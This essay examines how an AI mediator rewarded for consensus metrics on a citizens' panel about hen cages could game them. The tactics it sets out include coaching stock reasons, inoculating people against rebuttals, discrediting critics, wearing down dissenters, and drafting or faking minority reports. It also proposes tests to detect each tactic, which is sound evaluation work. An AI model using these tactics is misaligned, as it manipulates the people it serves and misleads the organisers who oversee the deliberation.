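Borrowing a reason from someone else shouldn't count as gaming, because most education would then count too. Almost everyone who has a reason for or against cages for hens got it from somebody else, since few people have studied hens. A citizens' assembly spends much of its time listening to experts so that members can acquire reasons they didn't have before.

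Where a reason came from doesn't determine whether it is a stock reason. Someone might support a ban because an AI told her that caged hens cannot nest. If she would reconsider on learning that they can, she has a good reason. Another person might think up an ingenious argument himself, but only to defend a view he would hold without it.

Where people got a reason still affects how much organisers can conclude from the number who give it. If 70 people arrive at the same reason independently, that is some evidence that it is a good one, but if they all got it from one mediator, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the mediator's own statement.

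### Taking a reason away

Organisers could test whether a view depends on a reason by giving people evidence against that reason. They could ask each endorser for their main reason, then give a random half evidence against it and the other half evidence against a reason they had not mentioned. For example, someone who objects to cages because hens cannot nest might learn that some modern cages contain nest boxes. If views depend on the stated reasons, the first half should change their views more. To avoid misleading people, organisers would have to use true evidence or say openly that it is hypothetical.

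The results would need careful scoring. Suppose each independent reason adds 1 to a person's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds they give themselves of being right.

| Reasons held | Confidence before | Confidence after losing one reason | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |

Both people respond correctly, and both lose exactly 1 in log-odds. But scoring the drop in percentage points would favour the person with fewer reasons, so a mediator could score better by leaving people with only one. Scoring in log-odds avoids this in theory, although small errors in reported confidence become large errors in log-odds near 100 percent. Some reasons also can't be shown to be false. If organisers excluded people who say that confining animals for cheap food is simply wrong, the mediator could teach that answer to everyone whose view seemed likely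 to fail.

The mediator can also coach people to pass this test. If organisers only ask what would change someone's mind, the mediator can add a line to the card: "I would reconsider if it turned out that caged hens could nest." People can say this without meaning it. If organisers measure whether people actually change their positions, the mediator can advise them to shift a little whenever evidence contradicts their main reason. Showing them evidence against a reason they hadn't mentioned would not expose this coaching, because the advice applies only to the reason they gave.

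Organisers could respond by showing weak evidence to some people and strong evidence to others, since strong evidence should change a thoughtful person's view more. A mediator that knew the evidence in advance could tell people which findings to believe. If it didn't know, it would have to teach them to judge evidence for themselves, which would be education rather than coaching.

But the mediator could have steered even people who passed this version honestly. It might persuade all 84 endorsers that all that matters is whether hens can nest, and never mention disease, egg prices or farmers' livelihoods. Their views would depend on the reason they gave and would change if it proved false, but the mediator would have chosen the only reason they considered.

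## How could an AI protect a view from rebuttal?

A good rebuttal should bring up whatever the mediator left out. On the hen-cage panel, the organisers tell the 84 endorsers that a ban would raise the price of eggs for poor households and move production abroad. People who have already weighed this should have an answer, and people who haven't may waver, so the 66 who keep their view should be the more thoughtful ones. But a mediator rewarded for the number of people who keep their view could prepare them for the rebuttal, and teaching them to dismiss an objection may take less effort than helping them answer it.

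### Inoculation

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that exposure to a weakened argument can help people resist persuasion, much as exposure to a weakened virus helps the body resist infection. First, a warning that someone will attack their belief makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to defend it. Then they see a weak version of the attack along with a refutation. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, gives the pattern as "people may try to manipulate you by saying X", followed by "this is not true, because Y".

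The mediator could protect a view from rebuttal in two sentences: "Egg producers will try to frighten you with talk of poor families. In fact, most households spend very little on eggs." This doesn't mention the households for which eggs are a large expense, or production moving abroad.

A meta-analysis of inoculation experiments found that the treatment protected people about as well against arguments it had never mentioned as against those it had refuted. The mediator therefore wouldn't need to know which rebuttal the organisers had chosen. Resistance was as strong after a moderate delay as immediately, but it decayed after two weeks, so the mediator might have to repeat the treatment before a test at four weeks. A greater sense of threat did not significantly increase resistance. This counts somewhat against McGuire's theory, but an optimizer could keep whichever messages worked without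 relying on that theory.

The procedure requires only that people already hold the intended attitude and that the designer knows some of the arguments they may encounter, so it can protect a false belief as well as a true one. Early experiments protected uncontroversial beliefs, such as those about the safety of toothbrushing. Later ones covered abortion, animal testing and legalizing marijuana, where a researcher could write a treatment for either side. A mediator could likewise inoculate the 84 endorsers against the case for cages and the 16 dissenters against the case for a ban.

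AI systems can already write such treatments. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested AI-assisted articles that warned people about false election rumours, and found a lasting reduction in belief in the rumours. In one comparison, confidence in a rumour rose by 1.01 points among untreated people and by 0.05 points among those who had read a warning. The articles also raised confidence in national elections, but that effect disappeared within a week. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) then tested AI-written material both as articles and as chatbot conversations, with 5,432 registered US voters in the first wave.

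The University of Oulu's *Research: AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation* describes a small study of 65 participants in which talking with a chatbot made people more resilient to health misinformation than reading educational material or writing essays did. All of these treatments targeted falsehoods. An AI could write the same kind of warning against a true claim, but a convincing refutation might be harder to produce.

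A mediator could also make people feel that they had already defeated a strong argument. In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023), 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read three arguments against such tests. The researchers told some students that these were the strongest arguments available and others that the same arguments were the weakest. The students then wrote down their thoughts. After a sham computer analysis, half were told that they had refuted the message very well, and the other half that their thoughts supported their own opinion. In the first half, students' certainty about their opinion averaged 7.0 on a nine-point scale when the message was labelled strong and 6.12 when it was labelled weak. The label made no clear difference in the second half.

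A second experiment on another topic had similar results. But every student received some feedback, so the "weak" label may have lowered certainty as much as the "strong" label raised it. The students also didn't face a further attack on their view. Still, the experiments make it plausible that a mediator could present a weak objection, congratulate people on answering the best argument against a ban, and leave them more certain of their view.

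### "Others will tell you"

A warning can protect a view from rebuttal without refuting anything. *Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) describes speakers who assert something and add that their listeners will later hear evidence against it, implying that this evidence is misleading or that they have already taken it into account. The mediator might write, "Others will tell you that a ban hurts the poor, but cages should go." Begby, a philosopher, argues that it can be rational to accept such a warning. If a listener has good reason to believe what someone says about hens, she also has good reason to trust that person's assessment of the evidence about hens, which includes the warning. She therefore can't easily accept the claim and reject the warning.

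Begby's second argument comes from probability theory. Evidence changes a belief most when it is unexpected, and a warning makes the objection expected. Suppose a panel member is 80 percent confident that a ban is right, or odds of 4 to 1. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance that credible critics would raise the objection about prices if the ban is right, and an 80 percent chance if it is wrong. Hearing the objection should then halve her odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent confidence. But if the mediator has told her that critics will raise it, she expects to hear it whether or not the ban is right, so hearing it doesn't change her odds.

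In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) replies that the listener should have lowered her confidence when she heard the warning, because she learned from it that credible people disagree.

| | At the start | After the warning | After the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | – | 67% |
| Warning, and she responds as Butzer recommends | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| Warning, and she discounts the objection entirely | 80% | 80% | 80% |

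Butzer imagines asking a stranger for the time and being told that it is 2 PM but that others may say it is 4 PM. This warning should make anyone trust the stranger less. When a professor of constitutional law gives a similar warning about a court case, listeners may be right to ignore television pundits who disagree. But on Butzer's account, this is because the professor knows more than the pundits, and listeners could have ignored the pundits without the warning. The warning wouldn't justify ignoring another professor of equal standing.

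Begby replied to an earlier critic that preemption works best when listeners have good reason to trust the speaker and know nothing about the person who will disagree. Butzer thinks these listeners should still lower their confidence when they hear the warning, though perhaps only slightly.

Butzer seems right about a bare report that others disagree. But a warning can also show that the speaker knew about an objection and still held their view, which matters if the speaker is good at telling sound objections from unsound ones. Suppose an honest mediator dismisses 90 percent of unsound objections and 10 percent of sound ones. Someone who gave the price objection a 50 percent chance of being sound should lower that to 10 percent after the mediator dismisses it. A mediator rewarded for rebuttal resistance would dismiss every objection, so its dismissal should leave the chance at 50 percent.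 Panel members who couldn't tell this mediator from an honest one would make a reasonable inference from a false assumption, like the users in the number puzzle who took a sycophantic chatbot's examples for a fair sample.

The rebuttal test would not detect any of this. One person lowered her confidence to 67 percent when warned and the other stayed at 80 percent, but both would still support a ban after the organisers presented the objection.

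### Distrust of outsiders

A mediator could discredit the people likely to object to a view, so that it wouldn't need to anticipate their particular objections. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside views. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear from outsiders, perhaps only because they get their news from like-minded friends. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders, and this distrust is one of the beliefs that hold the group together. Nguyen's main example is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. According to the research Nguyen draws on, Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and gave his listeners reasons to doubt the integrity of anyone who disagreed.

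Exposure to a missing argument can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. If the mediator has said that the egg industry will send people with sad stories about poor families, its prediction comes true when such a person appears. Nguyen adds that members of an echo chamber may reason carefully and still become more mistaken, because they start from misplaced trust.

A rebuttal test exposes omission, so it may push an optimizer towards discrediting people instead. If the mediator never mentioned egg prices, the panel would be in a bubble, and the organisers' rebuttal would probably change many minds. The mediator would rightly score badly. If it had taught people to distrust anyone who mentions egg prices, it might score very well.

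Discrediting a source doesn't always work, however. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments in which 1,223 people read misleading AI-generated articles. Some first read a warning meant to reduce their trust in AI-generated information. It did, but it didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's content afterwards worked better. One of the articles argued for trickle-down economics, and people who distrusted AI may still have found its argument persuasive. A warning about an opponent's financial motives might be more effective than one about AI in general, but the experiments didn't test that.

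### The 66 who held firm

People can resist an argument without answering it. *Let Me Think about It* (Valli and Nai, 2022) lists eight strategies for resisting. One is arguing back, but others include thinking badly of the source, suspecting manipulation, recalling that many others agree, getting angry, and telling oneself that nothing could change one's mind. In the study, 528 Americans gave their views on a proposed quota for women candidates, saw a senator's statement against their position, and reported how they had responded. No single strategy explained who kept their view, but the overall effort people put into resisting helped them keep it, especially when they also thought carefully about the message.

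The study relied on people's own reports and did not assign strategies at random, so it can't establish what caused the resistance. But it suggests that organisers shouldn't assume the 66 endorsers kept their view by finding an answer. They could ask some further questions:

| Question | Someone who has answered the objection | Someone who has learned to dismiss its source |
|---|---|---|
| How would supporters of the objection put it? | Gives a version they would accept | Gives a caricature or describes the supporters |
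| Which part of it is true? | Grants, say, that eggs would cost more | Grants nothing |
| What is your answer? | Discusses prices or imports | Discusses the producers' motives |
| What if an animal charity had raised it? | Gives the same answer | Becomes less sure |
| How large a price rise would change your mind? | Names a figure, or explains why price isn't decisive | Says that the producers invented the problem |

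If coders found that 40 of the 66 addressed the objection and 26 only talked about who makes it, the organisers could report that 48 percent of the endorsers answered the rebuttal, instead of reporting that 79 percent resisted it. A mediator could still coach people to give stock answers to these questions, but it would have to teach them what the objection is.

Some people may be right to hold firm even when they can't answer an objection. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl points out that we can know a trick proof of 1 = 0 is misleading without finding the false step. He argues that this can also be true of controversial questions, especially when an argument uses methods that the listener isn't trained to evaluate. If a panel member can't find a flaw in an economist's statistical model of egg prices, that is only weak evidence that the model is right. So the organisers shouldn't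 treat every unanswered objection as a defeat. But Fantl is defending people who already know that they are right, and the organisers are running a rebuttal test because they can't tell which panel members know this.

### The strength of the challenger

The same panel can look firm or weak depending on who challenges it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, AI systems and several groups of people tried to persuade participants of positions on political issues. The people included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win a bonus of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after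 the conversation, and a control group talked about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

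Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person. If organisers measured rebuttal resistance as the share of people who did not switch sides, the score would be 52 percent against the AI and 66 to 76 percent against people. Replacing the AI with a human challenger could therefore raise the score by 14 to 24 points without making anyone more thoughtful.

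But the strongest challenger isn't necessarily the best test. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up. A panel member who conceded to such an AI might have had a considered view but been unable to keep up.

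The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Some people who give way during a rebuttal test may therefore return to their old view, whether or not they should.

A slower AI might be a fairer challenger. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to the length and speed of the debaters', it made about 12 claims per conversation and was as persuasive as the debaters who had practised against it. Organisers could use such an AI with every endorser and have someone check its claims beforehand. They would need to use the same challenger whenever they compared mediators. They would also need to prevent the mediator from influencing the choice of challenger, because a mediator that supplied its own rebuttals would be rewarded for weak ones.

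It is unclear how the 66 would do against this challenger, because the people in the experiments had not spent an evening with another AI that prepared them to resist.

### Improving the test

If a mediator had rehearsed panel members only on egg prices, an argument they hadn't seen would expose this. For example, the organisers could ask whether hens in large open flocks peck and injure one another more. Keeping the argument secret raises other problems, but inoculation may defeat the test even if nobody leaks the argument, because inoculation also protects people against objections that the treatment never mentioned. General distrust of the egg industry would protect them too, as long as the argument seemed to come from the industry.

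Unlike a written rebuttal, a real opponent can respond. If someone says that producers only care about profit, an egg farmer can show her accounts or ask what a supporter of the ban would do in her place. But a farmer with an obvious financial interest is also the easiest kind of opponent to dismiss. Farmers differ in how well they argue, too, and the gap between random members of the public and elite debaters suggests that a panel's score would depend partly on which farmer it met.

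The most informative remedy is probably to have a trusted source make the same argument. On Butzer's account, preemption fails when people hear the opposing view from someone they trust more than the person who warned them. The organisers could find a vet who supports a ban but thinks the price objection is serious, and have her present it to a random half of the endorsers while an industry group presents it to the rest. If the endorsers have answered the objection itself, their responses shouldn't depend much on who presents it.

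It may reasonably matter a little, because people who argue against their own side have less reason to exaggerate. The organisers would therefore need a comparison group of people who support a ban but have never talked to the mediator. Suppose these were the shares who kept their view:

| Group | Industry group makes the argument | Vet makes the argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
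| Panel whose mediator helped people answer the objection | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Panel whose mediator discredited the industry | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The two panels look equally firm when the industry makes the argument. When a vet makes the same argument, it becomes clear that discrediting the industry did not help the second panel deal with the argument itself.

One panel would be too small to show this reliably. With 42 people in each half and a comparison group of the same size, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps would be about 14 points, so a difference of 10 points could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about eight such panels. A mediator rewarded for passing this test might also discredit vets, or try to become the source that people trust most. The second strategy would be hard to detect, because people also come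 to trust a mediator that is honest and well informed.

### Protection against falsehoods

Inoculation can also help people, and researchers mostly study it as a way to protect them from lies. If a lobby group plans to circulate an invented figure about egg prices, a mediator helps the panel by warning it in advance. If the mediator waits until people have heard the figure, a correction may not fully undo its influence. The meta-analysis *Debunking*, which covers 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects, of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but that misinformation still persisted, with effects of 0.75 to 1.06. Corrections worked less well when people had thought of reasons to believe the false claim.

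There is also good evidence that inoculation can improve judgement instead of just making people suspicious. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Inoculation games and videos made people better at distinguishing reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical of news in general. An earlier reanalysis of five studies of two such games had instead found that players called more items false, including true ones. The newer analysis deserves more weight because it covers many more experiments.

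The method behind both analyses suggests a better way to score rebuttals. Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell two kinds of item apart from their general tendency to give one answer. Organisers could present some rebuttals that contain a clear factual error and others that are sound enough to change a reasonable person's answer, and then calculate

discrimination = z(share who hold firm against flawed rebuttals) − z(share who hold firm against sound ones)

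where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the panel had an equal number of each:

| | Hold firm against flawed rebuttals | Hold firm against sound rebuttals | Average resistance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mediation | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0.8 |
| After learning to judge arguments | 90% | 40% | 65% | 1.5 |
| After learning to dismiss critics | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 0.8 |

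Under ordinary rebuttal resistance, the mediator that taught people to judge arguments gets no credit, and the one that taught them to dismiss critics gets a large reward. Scoring discrimination instead reverses this, and a mediator that prepares people for the lobby group's invented figure gets full credit.

However, someone has to decide which rebuttals are sound. Independent experts could judge rebuttals on narrow factual questions, such as how much a ban would add to the price of a dozen eggs. They couldn't judge rebuttals to the claim that feeding people cheaply matters more than the comfort of hens, which may be the objection the panel most needs to consider.

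## How could an AI prevent or weaken a minority report?

No expert can settle an objection about values, such as the claim that cheap food matters more than the comfort of hens, but dissenters can put it on record. If the government bans cages and small egg farms start closing five years later, a minority report would show officials who expected this, why, and what they wanted done about it. The report also gives outsiders some evidence that nobody forced the agreement, since people who were free to object in public presumably had a choice.

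How a mediator would game this marker depends on how organisers score dissent. If they reward few open objections, the mediator can absorb dissent by making objections disappear without addressing them. If they reward a minority report and a reply from the majority, the mediator can pre-empt dissent by supplying a mild report before the dissenters write a strong one.

### One objection in three versions

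Suppose that some of the 16 dissenters on the hen-cage panel run small farms. The table shows what could happen to their objection.

| Version | Text | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The dissenters' own | "Small farms borrowed to buy the cages that the last rules required. A ban will bankrupt them unless the government first pays off those loans." | Nothing |
| Absorbed into the majority's statement | "We recognise the pressures on small farms and want a fair transition." | The loans, the demand and any sign that someone disagreed |
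| Pre-empted by a report that the mediator drafts | "Some members worry that farmers will need time to adapt." | The loans and the demand |

The majority can easily answer the last version by saying that farmers will have two years to adapt. But two more years won't pay off a loan, so that reply addresses a worry the farmers never raised.

The mediator can absorb the objection by reusing the farmers' vocabulary in its statement. If it then asks them whether the statement mentions small farms, they have to say yes, and someone tallying objections might mark theirs as resolved. The mediator can also use the vague word "fair", which the farmers can take to mean that the government will pay off their loans.

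The mediator could also make dissent tiring or embarrassing. It might ask holdouts to justify themselves again after every redraft, or remind them that 84 people are waiting to finish. If a fifth of the remaining dissenters gave up each round, five rounds would reduce 16 potential signatures to about five, the number in the invented panel, without anyone answering an objection.

### Minorities in the Habermas Machine

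The best evidence about real people is fairly encouraging. The Habermas Machine's developers trained it to win endorsement, which might have taught it to ignore minorities. Tessler and colleagues tested for this in their main experiments, where group members disagreed at the outset in 803 of 1,047 rounds. They used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight the statements gave to the minority:

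position of statement = w × average minority position + (1 − w) × average majority position

Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their weight w in the first statements was 0.29, equal to their share. After participants criticised the first statements, the minority's weight in the revised statements rose to 0.36. If the majority were at 1 on the line and the minority at −1, the average statement would have moved from 0.42 to 0.28. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statements appealed to the majority, which prompted the minority to criticise them, and that the machine then used this criticism.

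This is good evidence that an AI trained for endorsement doesn't have to ignore dissenters, at least in groups of about five, where one dissenter is a fifth of the voters. It is weaker evidence that the machine met the dissenters' demands, because the weight only measures where a text falls between two positions. A sympathetic sentence about small farms might move a statement towards the minority as much as a promise to pay off loans would. Outside raters found no clear difference between the machine and human mediators in whether statements included the minority view, although they thought the machine captured the majority view better.

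Although minorities gained weight in the text, they tended to lose members. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move towards the majority, so exposure alone probably doesn't explain the shift. Some people may have heard a good argument, and others may have given in.

The extra weight for minorities also wasn't guaranteed. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticises the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, because it readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. On the hen-cage panel, if all 84 endorsers preferred every draft without a compensation fund to every draft with one, a draft without the fund would win no matter how the other 16 voted. The paper calls for a rule that guarantees minorities some influence in every possible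 deliberation, so they can at least avoid the statements they dislike most.

Tessler and colleagues, who developed the machine, note in their 2026 article that organisers could choose a rule that amplifies minority voices, and that researchers working on a predecessor tried rules as extreme as counting only the most dissatisfied participant. Such a rule would give a mediator more reason to make concessions to the farmers, but also more reason to look for words that placate them, because the rule depends on how much they are predicted to like a statement, not on what the statement commits anyone to.

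### Summaries of a thousand opinions

When an AI summarises a large number of opinions, it represents minority opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 1,000 opinions from Americans about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI changes their lives. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

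Every model represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by only about 0.05 to 0.1 in how well they represented people overall. Splitting the opinions at random instead produced a gap of at most 0.002.

The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions, such as the view that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. Summaries also represented these opinions less well, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Fewer than 10 percent of the people in either minority belonged to both, so people with unusual views often didn't realise their views were unusual, and people who felt alone often held common views.

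The scores are approximate, since the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48. Some self-described minorities also wrote that they weren't sure what they thought, which any summary would struggle to represent. But nobody had rewarded these models for hiding dissent, so the gaps show roughly where an optimizer would start. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, add that minority views are often scarce in the text that models learn from. They call preserving minority perspectives "a non-trivial demand", but still favour using AI to summarise thousands of contributions because it could do work that now takes teams of trained facilitators.

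### When only AI models deliberate

Organisers might one day let AI delegates argue on people's behalf, or have several models discuss a large consultation before one of them writes it up. Two studies of discussions among AI models suggest that objections could be lost during these exchanges. Neither study involved human participants, so they don't show how people would respond to a mediator.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave groups of models 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories on contested issues. They broke each case into facts and had GPT-5 mark as critical any fact whose omission could change how someone judges the case. Each model received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After three rounds of discussion, between 21.7 and 72.4 percent of the critical facts no longer appeared in any model's response, depending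 on the model, the type of case and which models could see one another's messages. The models' positions also converged.

Discussion seems to have caused much of the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 67.8 percent of critical facts when all the models could read one another, but only 19.2 percent over three rounds without interaction. The lost facts also tended to be more specific than the surviving ones. In the hen-cage case, "farmers face pressures" would be more likely to survive than "farmers still owe money on their cages".

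Telling the models to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to help them keep the facts. A minority report by such models could therefore record that some of them disagreed but omit their reasons. Mixing models from three companies helped more, with these groups keeping 60 percent of critical facts, compared with 36 percent for groups of three OpenAI models.

Models may omit a fact from the third round because it has already been stated, so an omission doesn't prove that the fact was lost. Human annotators also agreed with the labels for critical facts only about 77 percent of the time. Still, the loss seems to matter. Wan and colleagues selected further moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. Groups of models got 19.2 percent of these cases wrong after discussion.

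Medical questions make it easier to tell whether a minority was right, because they have reference answers. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases in which AI agents with assigned medical roles discussed a question and agreed on an answer. In 5.11 percent of cases, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. In 28.76 percent, an agent's assigned authority distorted the reasoning, and in 9.33 percent the agents left a conflict unresolved.

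The figure of 5.11 percent may make the problem look smaller than it is. It appears to be a share of all audited cases, and probably only some of those had a correct minority to suppress. If one case in ten did, for example, the group would have overruled about half of the correct minorities. The rates are also uncertain because an AI auditor identified the failures. Medical experts who checked a sample rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found 6 it had missed among 200 other cases.

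The medical systems' task was to answer questions correctly, and nobody had rewarded them for unanimity. A mediator rewarded for unanimity would have an additional incentive to override a minority, whether or not the minority was right.

### What silence is worth

People who know something important may keep it to themselves if they expect to be penalized for dissenting. Joshi (2022), in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, argues that anyone who knows about social pressure against dissenting from a view should become less confident in that view. This is a philosophical argument about people, not an experiment.

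Joshi imagines three engineers who look after a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know the same two reasons to think it will hold, and each also knows a different reason to think it will break. If every reason carries equal weight, each engineer sees two reasons against one and concludes that the dam will hold, although together they know three reasons to think it will break and only two to think it will hold. Pressure not to criticise the dam prevents them from finding this out. An engineer who knows about the pressure should be less sure that the dam will hold, even without knowing what the others are holding back.

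The same reasoning applies to a panel without a minority report. Suppose the organisers think there is a 50 percent chance that a ban would bankrupt small farms, and that if it would, three of the dissenters know this from experience. Nobody will report the problem if it doesn't exist. The organisers then learn that nobody has reported it:

| Chance that each informed dissenter speaks up | Chance that all three stay silent | Chance that the problem is real, given the silence |
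|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 51% | 34% |

If participants can easily speak up and none do, there is almost certainly no problem. Their silence is much weaker evidence if the mediator has made speaking up tiring, but organisers who don't know about the pressure would still find it reassuring.

Joshi considers the objection that social pressure can be useful, since people are easily misled and pressure may stop false claims from spreading. Whatever its merits in general, this is a poor defence of a mediator rewarded when few people object, because the reward doesn't depend on whether an objection is sound. The mediator may even put more pressure on people with sound objections, because it can't persuade them with a good argument.

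### Dissent on demand

Requiring a minority report wouldn't solve the problem, because the mediator could write one. It could offer tired dissenters a ready-made draft to sign, as in the last row of the first table. If nobody dissented, it could assign someone to play devil's advocate, or play the part itself. In each case the panel would have a minority report and a reply to it.

Experiments with people suggest that dissent from an assigned devil's advocate does less than sincere dissent to make a majority think. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned that two other people also favoured a low award. A third person argued for a high one, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both conditions.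 The researchers then coded the thoughts that participants listed about the case.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. Groups with a sincere minority came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. So assigning the role seems to weaken dissent even when the advocate is known to believe the argument. The paper also reports that in an earlier comparison of this kind, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for the view they already held.

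In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, and that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. This suggests that the majority would learn little from a report it knew an AI had drafted, though none of these experiments involved AI.

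The compensation experiment also suggests a less obvious way to game the marker. The experimenters had scripted all the arguments, including those of the supposedly sincere dissenter. The conditions differed in whether participants believed the dissenter was sincere. A mediator might therefore make a majority think harder by inventing a convincing dissenter, which could even improve the discussion. But the report would contain only the objections the mediator chose to raise, and outsiders would take it as evidence that real people had felt free to disagree.

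### Taking up a minority's point

Good deliberation also makes objections disappear. Enríquez and colleagues describe deliberation as transforming disagreement rather than suppressing it, and cite evidence that people more readily accept a decision they dislike if they consider the process fair. If the farmers ask for a compensation fund and the majority adds one, the farmers may have no objections left to report. It would be unreasonable to mark the panel down for that, or to accuse the mediator of absorbing dissent because it suggested the fund.

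The difference is whether the dissenters got something for giving up their objection. This could be a change in the recommendation or a reason that persuaded them, such as evidence that an existing scheme already covers their loans. Organisers could ask each former dissenter, "What does the statement now commit the government to that it didn't before?" and, if the answer is nothing, "What changed your mind?" Farmers who had won a compensation fund could name it. If they had only won the word "fair", they would struggle with both questions, although a mediator could coach them to give a stock reason for the second.

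Researchers could also look for this difference in the published data from the Habermas Machine experiments by listing the concrete demands in minority critiques and counting how many the revised statements granted, rejected with a reason, or merely mentioned. If the statements granted many of the demands, the rise in weight from 0.29 to 0.36 would be much better evidence of fair treatment.

The majority may also hear the farmers out and still refuse to pay off their loans. Democratic groups are entitled to do that, and an accurate record would then list the farmers' objection as open. Counting open objections as failures therefore penalizes a mediator for reporting the disagreement.

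### Letting dissenters write unaided

One remedy is to let dissenters write their own report without the mediator and then judge whether the majority answered it. This would stop the mediator from replacing the farmers' demand with a milder one in the report, but the mediator could still wear people down beforehand. The organisers should therefore collect objections twice, once before the mediator drafts anything and again at the end, when some former supporters may have turned against the ban.

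They could then account for every early objection. Suppose each of the 16 dissenters starts with one. The majority grants 4 of them, 3 dissenters withdraw theirs and explain why, and 5 objections appear in the minority report. The other 4 are missing. An absorbed objection would usually be among the missing ones, but a count of signatures would not distinguish it from an objection the majority had granted.

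Deciding who should judge the majority's reply is harder. Dissenters know best what they meant, but some will reject any reply that doesn't give them what they want. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking dissenters separately whether the reply addressed their objection and whether it convinced them.

As a further check, the organisers could show independent readers the reply alongside four objections from different panels and ask which one it answers. Readers would often pick the wrong objection for "We understand these concerns and want a fair transition", because it could answer almost anything. They should do much better with "We won't pay off cage loans, because taxpayers shouldn't cover business risks", even if they disagree with it. A reply could pass this test by naming the loans without giving a reason, so readers would also have to say what reason it gave.

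Zaghouani proposes a related safeguard for the majority's statement, in which participants can challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Each person gets three challenges per round, plus up to two more if their group is poorly represented:

challenges = 3 + 2 × (1 − the group's share of representation)

Each dissenter in a 16 percent minority would get 4.68 challenges, compared with 3.32 for each member of the 84 percent majority. The proposal also includes an influence test, in which the system removes someone's contribution, rewrites the affected clause and measures the difference. This would reveal a clause that the farmers had not influenced, but it might miss the absorbed version, because removing the farmers' objection would probably also remove the sympathetic words about small farms. The organisers would have to check whether the recommendation changed as well as the wording.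 Nobody appears to have tested either safeguard on a real panel.

Banning all help with writing the report would favour confident writers over people who have a good objection but can't express it well. Enríquez and colleagues see helping such people as one of AI's most useful roles in deliberation. The organisers could provide a human helper, or a separate AI that isn't rewarded for reducing or softening dissent, and let the dissenters approve every sentence. They should also give the report to the majority before the final vote, because sincere dissent can improve the majority's thinking only if people read it while they can still change their minds.

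## Does combining markers make gaming harder?

Organisers who look at several markers together may catch a strategy that would have fooled them on one. For example, a mediator that wears dissenters down until they stop signing doesn't help the endorsers answer a rebuttal, and one that hands out stock reasons doesn't reduce the number of dissenters. How much this helps depends on how organisers combine the scores and whether some strategy raises all of them at once.

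### Average, minimum or pass mark

Suppose the organisers score two panels on hen cages from 0 to 100 on each marker. For dissent, they score how well the majority answered the minority report.

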